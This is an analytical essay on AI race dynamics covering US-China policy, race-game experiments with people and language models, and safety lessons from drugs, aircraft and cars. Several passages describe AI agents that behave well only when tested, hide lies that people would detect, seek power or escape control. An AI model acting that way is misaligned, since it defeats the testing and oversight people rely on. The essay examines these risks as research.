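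Chinese officials take loss of control seriously. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that policymakers have been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers describe. On 16 November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's essay on the challenges of governing AI, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026). Qing Yuan warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals people did not expect and threaten human survival. The essay also warned that military AI shortens the time for decisions and could turn a mistake into a war.

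The China analyst Matt Sheehan, whom jacquesthibs cites, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some readers think it reflects the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. If China's leaders share that view, a trust dilemma becomes more likely, because they would see an uncontrolled race as a danger to China too.

But the essay does not call for a slowdown. *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (求是网, 2026), an extract from it on the journal's website, calls for firm limits that keep AI under human control while leaving industry room to experiment. It suggests that states build trust by cooperating first on less sensitive matters such as disaster relief and public health. In July, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* (Zhong, 2026) had argued on the same website for speeding up governance rather than refusing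 to develop AI. Trust built through disaster relief may take years to extend to military AI, while developers release new models every few months.

The two countries therefore seem to be competing for overlapping but different things, which makes a deliberate race to superintelligence less certain. Companies still face pressure, because an American developer can lose customers to a cheap Chinese agent regardless of the Chinese government's views on superintelligence.

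### How the two governments answered the slowdown proposal

In his September essay, Amodei asked China to join a slowdown while urging the United States to keep its advantage. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) quotes his warning that a Chinese lead would put the United States and the world in grave danger. According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he wanted Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against smuggling and China's remote use of foreign data centres.

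Reports differ over who in China called this a Cold War tactic. Stan's headline attributes the phrase to Beijing, while The News International's *China state media slams Anthropic's AI slowdown call as 'Cold War' strategy* (2026) attributes it to state media. The foreign ministry's statement, as reported in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), does not mention the Cold War. The ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for open and inclusive development. *Qiushi*'s essay likewise blames repeated export controls for the loss of trust that has held up cooperation on military AI.

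China would have reason to object to an agreement that left it permanently behind, even if it feared loss of control as much as Amodei does. In Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, and China would need to be more than 11% confident of American restraint before holding back. If being left behind reduced that value to 3 for China, it would need to be more than 50% confident. At 2 or less, no amount of confidence would be enough. Amodei argues that the United States cannot safely give up its advantage to a government it does not trust. An agreement would therefore have to compensate China for its position or let it catch up.

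Trump's first response, Castillo and Chan report, was to say on 13 September that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". By 20 November, the day after he met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he was saying that the two had agreed to "some joint guardrails", according to jacquesthibs. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, though the two countries were still competing for supremacy.

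The change matters because in September Trump had treated a slowdown as an advantage for China, while in November he described limits that both sides would accept. But the agreement lacks detail. China's own record of the meeting is short, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. It also leaves much open, since an officer who approves an agent's list of targets is involved in the decision even with only a few seconds to check each one. If the other side's officers approve their targets faster, a commander has the same reason to cut checking as the business whose competitor answers clients in minutes.

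### How talk of a race can start one

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous even if no race exists. Such talk can make cooperation between governments harder, persuade other countries to start racing, and encourage developers to cut corners. They urged researchers to describe AI as a collaborative project instead.

In a trust dilemma, states can start racing without changing their goals. Suppose the United States and China will each hold back if they think the other is more than 50% likely to do so, and both put the chance at 60%. An American leader then gives a speech about winning, and China lowers its estimate to 40% and speeds up. The United States sees this and speeds up too, which gives the people who said there was a race evidence for it.

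ÓhÉigeartaigh's later chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction* goes further, concluding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). Some of these actors probably believe the story, and others may exaggerate the threat because they would profit from subsidies or lighter regulation. Rendall and colleagues compare this to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats.

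The claim is about superintelligence, where it is easier to defend than it would be for AI in general. China has strong AI companies, spends public money on the technology and sets national targets for its use, and it would probably do all of this whatever American executives said. A state's public silence is also weak evidence that it has no secret project. Still, the research weakens the case for treating a Chinese race to superintelligence as an established fact when deciding how long an American company may test its agents.

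Friendlier language could have the opposite effect by making each state think the other is more likely to hold back. Trump's remark about joint guardrails may do this a little. But a government that planned to keep racing could make the same remark, so the remark will reassure the other side only if inspectors, published rules or a visible delay follow.

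## What experiments and other industries show

Outsiders rarely learn why a company or government went ahead when it did, but in a laboratory game researchers can see every choice and know what each player stood to gain. The main experiments on AI races are based on a single theoretical model.

### The evolutionary race game

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) modelled a race between two teams for a large prize. A team that takes precautions pays a small cost and moves at speed 1. A team that skips them moves at a higher speed s, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned. Teams that finish together split the prize.

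The teams tend to copy others that earn more rather than work out their best strategy, so successful strategies spread through the population. A team may always take precautions, never take them, or start carefully and then copy its rival's last move.

In a short race, the prize outweighs everything the teams earn along the way. Two careful teams then share the prize at speed 1. Two careless teams reach it s times as fast, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − p. The careful pair does better if 1 is greater than s(1 − p), or

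p > 1 − 1/s

Care may still fail to spread, because a careless team beats a careful one and takes the whole prize. Suppose that a team is equally likely to meet either kind of rival. For every half-prize that a careful team can expect, a careless one gets three, at speed s and with a 1 − p chance of keeping them. Care therefore spreads only if

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between the two thresholds, all the teams would be better off being careful, but they end up careless. With five teams, the upper threshold rises to 94%, because a careful team is more likely to have at least one careless rival.

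Han and colleagues conclude that regulation would do harm when the risk of a setback is below 33%, because the teams then gain more from speed than they lose from setbacks. But they count only the teams' earnings. If outsiders lost nine times as much as the teams did in each setback, carelessness would be better for teams and outsiders combined only when the risk was below about 3%.

They also tried letting a careless team's disaster wipe out its careful rival's earnings. In a short race this hardly changed the results, because the careful team had already lost the prize and had little else to lose. A catastrophe that killed people on both sides would be much worse for a team than losing its winnings.

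Very long races work differently, because most of the money comes from products that the teams sell along the way. Suppose the market is worth 4 a round, precautions cost 1 and nobody inspects the teams. Copying a careful rival then pays once the risk is above 25%. But the teams would earn more if they all skipped precautions until the risk reached 50%, so between those levels they can be more careful than is profitable.

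Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) found in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* that carelessness is less common when a few teams have many competitors and most have only a few. The leading AI companies nearly all compete with one another, so this finding offers limited reassurance about them.

### People playing the game

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a version of this game on people. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished. Each participant played a company racing against one anonymous partner. In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe, which moved a player 1 step, and Unsafe, which moved a player 1.5 steps. Choosing Unsafe also earned 1.4 more points in that round, whatever the partner did. The race lasted at least five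 rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

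From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they weren't. The researchers added the 10% group later. Its players were less careful than the others by about a third of a standard deviation, but the difference was not statistically significant in a regression that controlled for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. In the 10% group, 69% of players came from South Africa, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two.

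The rules help to explain why the maximum chance of a setback mattered so little. In a nine-round race against a partner who always plays Safe, a player who also always plays Safe shares the prize and earns 59 points. With the maximum set at 90%, a player who plays Unsafe just once wins outright and earns 99 points on average. That player's chance of a setback is only 10%, because the full 90% applies only to a winner who never plays Safe.

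The partner's last move was the best predictor of Unsafe play in the main analysis. In the version without interactions between the predictors, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the partner had just done so, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%. Players who began with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later. Attitude to risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, did not predict Unsafe play.

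The paper's title refers to falling behind, but the evidence that falling behind leads players to choose Unsafe is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and lost significance when the researchers left the player's first move out of the analysis. Players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe partner played Unsafe slightly more often when they were ahead. A player who is far behind also has a simple reason to choose Unsafe. Only players who win or tie can suffer a setback, so someone who expects to lose can collect the extra 1.4 points a round without risk. Weak teams in the model of Armstrong and colleagues are careless for much the same reason.

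Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses of position and past moves, and they warn against treating the results as causal. Their planned regression accounted for some pairs being less careful than others throughout. In that regression, the effect of the partner's last move was less than half as large and just missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs.

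The researchers also fitted an evolutionary model to the results. If players strongly favour whatever earns more, the model predicts that at 90% most will start with Safe and then copy their partner. Real players were much less careful. To match their behaviour, the researchers had to assume that earnings hardly mattered. Under that assumption, a player would copy a strategy that earned 10 points more only 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

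Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't measure the effect of race pressure. Since Unsafe paid more in every round, people playing alone might also have chosen it often.

### Language models playing the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), a group that included the two researchers who had run the human experiment, gave the game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, the models' average share of Unsafe moves ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people.

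A model could match the human average without playing like a person. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54% of the time. But its rival's last move, the best predictor of what people did, did little to predict the model's next choice. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, whereas people hardly adjusted. People also differed from each other much more than repeated runs of most models did.

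When the prompt described a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company that asked a model whether to launch a product might therefore get the answer it wanted by changing one sentence of the prompt.

Some models may not have understood the game. The main test of this used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. Its share of Unsafe moves also changed with the story used to present the rules, from none in one version to about a third in another. Larger models may have understood the game better, but these results are a poor guide to how companies run by people would behave.

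### Role-playing an AI race

Role-play exercises are less controlled but let players sign treaties, spy and break promises. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) reflect on 43 games of Intelligence Rising that three of the researchers ran between 2020 and 2024. Teams play two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, they divide their research effort and choose up to two policy actions, some of them secret.

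Companies in these games usually raced. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority in private. Some teams signed agreements to slow down, then carried on in secret. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same final turn. Each then rolled dice to see whether its system was safe, and a single unsafe system was enough to end the game badly. Teams that fell behind sometimes used force to stop the leader from deploying. The best results came when teams recognised the danger early, built trust over several years of game time and agreed to strict verification, usually under pressure from governments.

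The players knew more about AI than most people do. In at least 25 of the games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, or were training to. They raced anyway, which suggests that understanding the danger isn't enough to prevent a race, though they were playing roles and had goals to meet.

Some of the findings were built into the game, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed so that companies would outpace governments that did not act early. They also judged what happened in the games and wrote up the lessons, and they had filled in records for only 17 of the 43 games. The exercises are more useful for showing how an agreement might fail than for estimating how often one would.

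### What games leave out

In the experiment with pairs, players could lose at most a few pounds they had just earned. Their fixed fee of £2 was safe, and one player's setback never hurt the other. A director deciding whether to deploy a dangerous agent might have much more to lose, including the company and possibly their own life, but would also have far more to gain. It is hard to say whether the larger losses or the larger gains would matter more.

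The experiment also leaves out disasters that hit both sides, which is where the theoretical models differ most. Shared danger might make people more careful because they would suffer from their own recklessness, or it might make them stop taking care, as in Tan's model, because a reckless rival could ruin them anyway. An experiment in which one player's setback wiped out both players' earnings would help to settle this, especially if some participants played alone for comparison.

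Companies also have lawyers, regulators, reputations and customers, none of which appear in the game. Drug makers, whom Carlsmith cites as a counterexample to a race to the bottom, have all of these.

### Why drug makers test for years

In 1937 an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous liquid and sold it without testing its safety. The medicine killed more than 100 people, many of them children. No law required a safety test, and officials could seize the medicine only because the company had called it an "elixir", which was supposed to contain alcohol. The next year Congress made companies show that new drugs were safe before selling them. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required proof that drugs worked.

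A rule like this removes much of the race pressure, because no company can overtake another by skipping trials. Since 1984, American law has also let companies recover up to five years of the patent life they lose to testing and review, which makes waiting less expensive. A company that enters the market late can still do well. Lipitor was the fifth drug of its kind on the American market, and it became the best-selling drug in the world.

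Askell and colleagues describe three sources of pressure to make products safe: the market, the courts and regulation. They think all three are probably weaker for AI companies than in most industries. The market alone does little to make medicines safe, because patients can't judge a pill by looking at it and rely on regulators to examine the evidence.

Even this system can miss a danger. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, a few months after its rival Celebrex came out. In 2000 a trial found more heart attacks among people taking Vioxx than among those taking an older painkiller, but Merck argued that the older drug was protecting the heart. It withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after another trial, and later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits, about two years of the drug's sales. Because heart attacks are common, doctors could not tell which ones the drug had caused, and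 it took a controlled comparison to detect the risk.

The drug industry shows that companies can compete fiercely without cutting back on testing if the law makes them all test. It is much weaker evidence that they would test as much without such a law.

### The 737 MAX

Aircraft makers have even stronger reasons to be careful, because crashes are widely reported and airlines are expert customers. Flying became far safer during the decades in which Boeing and Airbus competed.

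The 737 MAX is an exception, and competition contributed to it. In December 2010 Airbus announced a version of its A320 with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but in 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, prepared to order hundreds of Airbus jets. Boeing decided to put new engines on its existing 737, which was quicker than developing a new aircraft. It told airlines that pilots of the older 737 would not need expensive simulator training to fly the MAX.

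The new engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing left this software out of the pilots' manual, so even expert customers could not judge the risk. Faulty readings set off the software in both crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. (Carlsmith dates the crashes to 2017, the year the plane entered service.) Congressional investigators later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake in a simulator, while the company's safety analysis assumed a response time of four seconds.

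Boeing paid heavily for this, and its deliveries fell from 806 airliners in 2018 to 380 in 2019. But the prospect of such losses deters a company only if it believes the danger is real. If executives think a precaution would lower the chance of a $20 billion loss by 0.1 percentage points, the precaution is worth $20 million to them. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if pilots turned out to need simulator training, which would come to $150 million on Southwest's first order of 150 planes.

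After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the US regulator estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more over the life of the fleet, but it let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

### Self-driving cars

Developers of self-driving cars also felt they were in a race. In a 2016 message that came out in court, the head of Uber's programme told the company's chief executive that they had to win. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car had detected her more than five seconds before hitting her, but its software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also turned off the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving. Uber stopped testing in Arizona and sold its self-driving unit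 in 2020, though the unit's heavy losses were another reason to sell.

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, was expanding quickly in San Francisco alongside its rival Waymo. In October 2023 one of its cars hit a woman whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended the company's permits and accused it of misrepresenting its cars' safety. The chief executive resigned within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis a year later, after spending more than $10 billion. Waymo kept its permits and went on expanding.

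Regulators therefore penalized Cruise for recklessness, and a competitor with a better record benefited. They could penalize Cruise because the failure was visible, happened on a public road and had an obvious party to blame.

Blame is harder to assign when a person is supposed to be supervising. Tesla has kept selling driver-assistance software despite fatal crashes, and it tells drivers they are responsible for watching the road. A Florida jury found the company partly to blame for one death and ordered it to pay about $243 million, but only in 2025, six years after the crash.

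### An agent that behaves well in tests

In these industries, safety was profitable when people could see failures, when the seller had to bear much of the harm, and when customers or regulators could judge the product. All three conditions can hold for an AI agent's everyday mistakes. If a personal agent pays the wrong bill or deletes a user's email, the user will notice, complain and perhaps switch to a competitor. Developers therefore have good commercial reasons to prevent such mistakes, and competition may strengthen those reasons.

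Carlsmith worries about an agent that behaves well in tests, which is harder to catch. Suppose an agent does something dangerous in one task out of 100,000. Testers who run 10,000 tasks have less than a 10% chance of seeing it. If customers then give the agent a million tasks a day, it will do the dangerous thing about ten times a day. Drug trials can miss rare side effects for the same reason, so regulators keep collecting reports after a drug goes on sale.

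More testing would eventually reveal a failure that occurs at random, but it might never reveal one in an agent that can tell when it is being tested. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which a researcher tried to keep simulated organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. The researcher tested each new mutant separately and deleted the ones that copied too quickly. The organisms evolved to stop copying during the test and start again afterwards.

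The car industry has had a human-made version of this problem. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Buyers could not tell, and most of the harm was to other people who breathed the air. The cars passed every official test for years, until researchers measured their exhaust on the road. A drug cannot act differently in this way because it cannot detect whether it is being used in a trial or in ordinary treatment. A law requiring long trials for AI agents could stop rivals from skipping them, as similar laws do for drug makers, but it would not make the trials reliable.

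Developers could also watch agents in real use, as researchers did with Volkswagen's cars, but an agent might wait to misbehave until it had more influence.

Developers may also avoid bearing much of the harm their agents cause. A developer whose agent asks users to approve sensitive actions can blame the user, as Tesla blames drivers. If several companies' agents each contributed to a disaster, courts might struggle to decide which one had caused it. Boeing faced lawsuits and lost orders, but after a catastrophe that permanently took power away from people, no court or customer would be able to penalize the developer.

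## How much the power-seeking argument depends on the race

An agent that behaves well only in tests could fool even a developer with no competitors. So part of the argument that power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe might hold even without a race. The probabilities Carlsmith assigned to the argument's six premises allow a rough estimate of how much of it would.

### Where race pressure enters

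Carlsmith gave the six premises, in order, probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%. Each figure assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying them gives about a 5% chance that all six are true. He has since raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, so the figures are more useful for comparing cases than for forecasting.

Competition has little effect on the first premise, that the relevant systems become possible and affordable by 2070. It may bring the date forward, but it can't change whether such systems are possible at all. Anyone who thinks today's agents already fit the description can assign this premise a probability of 100%, which multiplies every total by about 1.5.

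The second premise concerns the incentives to build and deploy such systems. Carlsmith gives it 80%, mainly because planning and strategic awareness would help with many tasks. His doubt is that collections of specialised tools might do the same work. A race could reduce that doubt, though usefulness still accounts for most of the incentive. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that competition between laboratories and between countries selects for more autonomous AI, and a company that was content to sell narrow tools may want an agent once its rival has one.

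A race affects the third premise, on the difficulty of alignment, by leaving less time to work on alignment. Carlsmith gives this premise 40%, partly because he thinks 50 years is a long time to make progress. He also lists competition among the reasons an unsafe system might look attractive to deploy, which overlaps with the fourth premise. Keeping the third premise at 40% avoids counting competition twice, though it probably understates the effect of a race.

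Competition most directly affects the fourth premise, that deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage. Carlsmith has doubts about this premise because he thinks smaller failures would come first and put people on guard, and companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid losses on that scale. But he expects less responsible developers to go ahead anyway, and others to follow for fear of being left behind.

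The fifth premise concerns whether people would correct the problem before a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, grew into humanity permanently losing power. They could recall products, pass laws and shut systems down. A race makes correction harder because safe methods may be more expensive or make a system less capable, which AI researchers call an "alignment tax". Anyone using safe AI to contain unsafe AI would then be at a disadvantage.

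The sixth premise, that permanent loss of power would be an existential catastrophe, is mostly a judgement about value, and a race makes no difference to it.

The table sets Carlsmith's figures beside invented ones for weak and intense race pressure.

| Premise | Weak pressure | Carlsmith's figure | Intense pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems are possible | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build and deploy | 70% | 80% | 90% |
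| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 4. Deployed systems do great damage | 45% | 65% | 80% |
| 5. The damage grows until people lose power | 30% | 40% | 55% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **2.3%** | **5.1%** | **9.8%** |

On these numbers, catastrophe is about four times as likely in an intense race as in a weak one. Even in a weak race the risk is about one in 43, which would be intolerable in almost any other technology.

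### Premises that move together

No single premise accounts for most of the difference. If intense pressure changes only Carlsmith's figure for the second premise, the total rises to 5.8%. Changing only the fourth raises it to 6.3%, and changing only the fifth raises it to 7.1%. These three increases add up to 3.8 percentage points, but changing all three premises at once adds 4.6, because their probabilities are multiplied together.

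The connection between the premises also matters to someone who doesn't know how intense the race will be. Suppose that the weak and intense cases are equally likely. The risk is then the average of 2.3% and 9.8%, or 6.1%. A forecaster who averaged each premise separately and multiplied the averages would get only 5.2%. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which turns Carlsmith's premises into an interactive calculation, gives the general rule for two uncertain quantities x and y:

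E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

E is the average, and the covariance, cov, is positive when the two quantities tend to be high together. The interactive calculation sets the covariance to zero, although its makers say the true value probably isn't zero. If race pressure makes several premises more likely at once, setting it to zero understates the risk.

Carlsmith's own method can avoid the mistake. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, conditional probabilities can be multiplied even when the events are not independent. But the forecaster has to imagine properly that the earlier premises have come true, which Carlsmith warns is difficult. In the example, suppose we learn that people had strong incentives to deploy agents and that the agents did a trillion dollars of damage. Both are more likely in an intense race, so the probability that the race is intense rises from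 50% to 70%. The fifth premise should then have a probability of 47%, not the plain average of 42.5%. Someone who pictures the same accident in an otherwise calm world will be too optimistic about the clean-up, because the hurry that helped cause the accident would probably still be there.

### How far to trust the numbers

Nobody has measured how much race pressure changes any of these premises. Carlsmith's figures already allow for some competition, so even the weak column includes some rivalry. He reports that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. The whole gap between the weak and intense cases fits inside that range. When he put low and high values on every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Open Philanthropy also asked outside reviewers for their own figures, and *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential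 Risk* calculates their median as 9.15%. A curve fitted to their answers puts about a tenth of experts above 17%.

The exercise is better at showing what someone would have to believe to hold that the race is nearly the whole problem. They would have to think that, without the race, the probabilities of the second, fourth and fifth premises would fall to about 40%, 25% and 20%, which brings the overall probability down to 0.5%. That view is possible, but it requires great confidence about how a monopolist would behave.

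The result also depends on which premises stay fixed. If a weak race lowered the probability of the third premise to 30% by leaving more time for alignment research, and an intense race raised it to 55%, the totals would be 1.8% and 13.4%.

Competitive pressure cannot make the power-seeking argument sound if its core claim is wrong. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case rests on a strong version of the claim that agents with very different goals would all seek power, and that none of the leading defences establishes a version strong enough. If he is right and the third premise deserves 4% rather than 40%, the total under intense pressure falls to about 1%, less than half the original figure for weak pressure. Whether agents would seek power at all therefore affects the total more than the intensity of the race does.

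Some experts have estimated the risk from competition itself, though for smaller disasters than Carlsmith's. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 specialists over three rounds in late 2025. Their study defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, a tenth of the threshold in Carlsmith's fourth premise. The specialists put the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics by 2030 at 16.6% if companies and governments took no new steps against AI risks, and at 7% if they took practical and cost-effective ones. For AI misalignment, the figures were about 17% and 9%.

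The specialists evidently thought that modest measures could considerably reduce the risk from competition. But Saeri and colleagues described those measures only briefly, so each specialist may have imagined a different set. The categories also overlap. In Carlsmith's argument, competition causes harm largely by leading developers to deploy misaligned systems, so adding the two risks together would count some disasters twice.

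Carlsmith's total for the six premises covers only misaligned power-seeking, and a race might cause other harms, so a low total would be no reason to think racing is safe. Rendall and colleagues count loss of control as the third danger of an AI race, after being overtaken by a rival and starting a war. *Against racing to AGI* adds that some risks may move in opposite directions, since learning that misaligned AI is unlikely to take over could make catastrophic misuse more likely.

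### Deployment without a race

A developer with no rivals may still be wrong about whether its agent is safe. With the payoffs from the first launch example, it would skip the extra test if it was more than about 96% sure that the agent was safe.

Suppose one in five of the systems a monopolist builds is misaligned, and its ordinary tests catch nine in ten of those. A system that passes has only a 2.4% chance of being misaligned, so the monopolist deploys it. But if misaligned systems can recognise a test and only three in ten are caught, the real chance is 15%, and the monopolist should have waited. Its logic was sound and nobody was pressuring it, but it wrongly assumed that the tests worked as well on a deceptive agent as on a clumsy one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also mentions the human tendency to see one's own conduct as good. That tendency would make the assumption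 easier to accept, and it affects people whether or not they have competitors.

A developer might also deploy an agent despite safety doubts because it is too useful to withhold, like Carlsmith's clever chimpanzees. Suppose that a pandemic will kill one person in a hundred unless an agent designs a vaccine, and that only one government has such an agent. Even without selfishness or rivalry, a government that cared equally about everyone alive, and treated a catastrophe as the death of them all, would use the agent at any risk of catastrophe below 1%. Ten such emergencies, each with a risk just under 1%, would carry a combined risk of nearly 10%. If the government also counted a hundred future people for each person now alive, it would accept a risk of only about 0.01%, but few governments reason that way during a pandemic.

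Some deployments might not require a strong incentive. Carlsmith mentions scientists who build and release such a system out of curiosity, and systems that get out without anyone meaning to deploy them. He would add perhaps a percentage point or two to his total estimate to account for power-seeking catastrophes that do not fit his premises.

### Many developers, each deciding alone

Twenty developers could bring about a disaster without competing at all. Suppose that each sells to a different market, ignores the others, and deploys an agent with a 2% chance of a serious failure. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

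1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

Suppose each developer could truthfully say that its own agent was 98% likely to be safe. If the risks were independent, the chance that at least one agent was unsafe would be about 10% with five developers and about 64% with fifty.

Failures may not be independent, because developers use similar methods and sometimes the same underlying model. If all twenty agents had exactly the same flaw, the chance of any failure would stay at 2%, but they would all fail together. If there were a 1% chance of a shared flaw and a further 1% chance of a separate flaw in each agent, the chance of at least one failure would be 19%.

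As the number of developers grows, the decision to release a dangerous design also depends more on whichever developer is most optimistic about its safety. Suppose twenty developers are considering the same design, which has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Each would release it only if it estimated the risk at below 5%, and each has an independent 5% chance of underestimating the risk that badly. The chance of release is 5% with one developer, but 64% with twenty, since only one of them has to make the mistake. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. It arises even if every developer is well-meaning, and the average developer's judgement hardly matters.

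But more developers might also make each failure less dangerous. *the polarity problem draft*, a philosophy paper, suggests that a world with several powerful AI systems tends to be safer than a world that one system dominates. Carlsmith notes that a power-seeking system might have to contend with aligned systems working for people, and with other misaligned ones. In the example with twenty developers, at least one failure is about 17 times as likely as with one developer. Having twenty developers is therefore safer overall only if it makes each failure at least 17 times less likely to grow into a permanent loss of human power. That is a large reduction for rival systems to achieve, particularly as Carlsmith expects that many misaligned systems could together disempower people without any one of them being in charge.

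An agreement to slow down would not cover all of these cases. If two leading companies slowed down together, they would remove much of the pressure on each other, but they would not affect the eighteenth developer, who was never trying to catch up. Restraining that developer would require a rule that binds everyone able to build such a system.

### Once the danger is public

These routes support the view that the power-seeking argument holds without the race, and that the race strengthens it. People would deploy some unsafe agents through error, need or sheer numbers, and competition leads them to deploy more. On the other reading, the race makes the argument believable. Anyone who predicts that developers will deploy dangerous agents has to explain why they would ignore a warning, and the obvious explanation is that a rival may go ahead anyway.

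The two readings diverge when evidence of danger becomes public. Suppose that error, usefulness, the number of developers and the race each have an independent 30% chance of leading to a disastrous deployment. The chance of such a deployment is 76% with the race and 66% without it, so removing the race lowers the chance by only 10 percentage points. Now suppose that public evidence cuts each of the other three chances to 10% but leaves the race's at 30%. The chance of a disastrous deployment is then 49% with the race and 27% without it, so removing the race lowers it by 22 points.

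If the race only amplifies the risk, a clear warning should remove much of it. A monopolist that had overrated its tests would stop, and a government would save the agent for real emergencies. Liability rules and better tests would help further. Carlsmith doubts that warnings will be enough even so, partly for reasons that don't involve rivalry. Developers may recognise a problem without knowing how to solve it, and may train away only the symptom. For example, an agent penalised for lying may learn to avoid only the lies that people detect. Warnings could also become rarer as agents get better at judging what they can get away with, and people might mistake the decline for success.

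If developers ignore a warning because of the race, the warning can stop them only by changing what rivals expect of each other. Tan doubts that it would, but *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* presents a model in which it can. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, evidence that raised both states' estimate of the danger from 5% to 20% would move them past the model's 10% cutoff and into a trust dilemma.

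Roussel and colleagues describe two possibilities besides those where states race or face a trust dilemma. In one, both states think a catastrophe would be harmful enough that they see no meaningful gain in racing, so both pause. In the other, the leader pauses out of fear while the state behind it races on. Public evidence could produce either outcome. A warning that frightens only the leader would leave the decision to the state with less experience of the technology, so it matters a great deal whether both governments believe it.

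Past warnings have had mixed results. Carlsmith notes that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on climate change in the 1980s, yet emissions remain a problem. By contrast, several countries cut back on nuclear power after well-publicised accidents, and people have largely refrained from cloning humans. A country that gave up nuclear power could burn gas instead, and countries don't need human cloning to keep up with their neighbours. Fossil fuels were much harder to do without. If powerful agents turn out to be as useful as their developers hope, they will resemble fossil fuels more than cloning, although a disaster caused by an agent might be quicker and easier to trace than climate change.

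In the autumn of 2026, after executives had publicly warned about the pace, Anthropic delayed a training run while other companies kept releasing models. This fits the view that competition pushes developers past warnings, but it is only a partial test, because those companies might also have kept releasing models if they thought that their current agents were safe enough and that the real danger lay in later ones.
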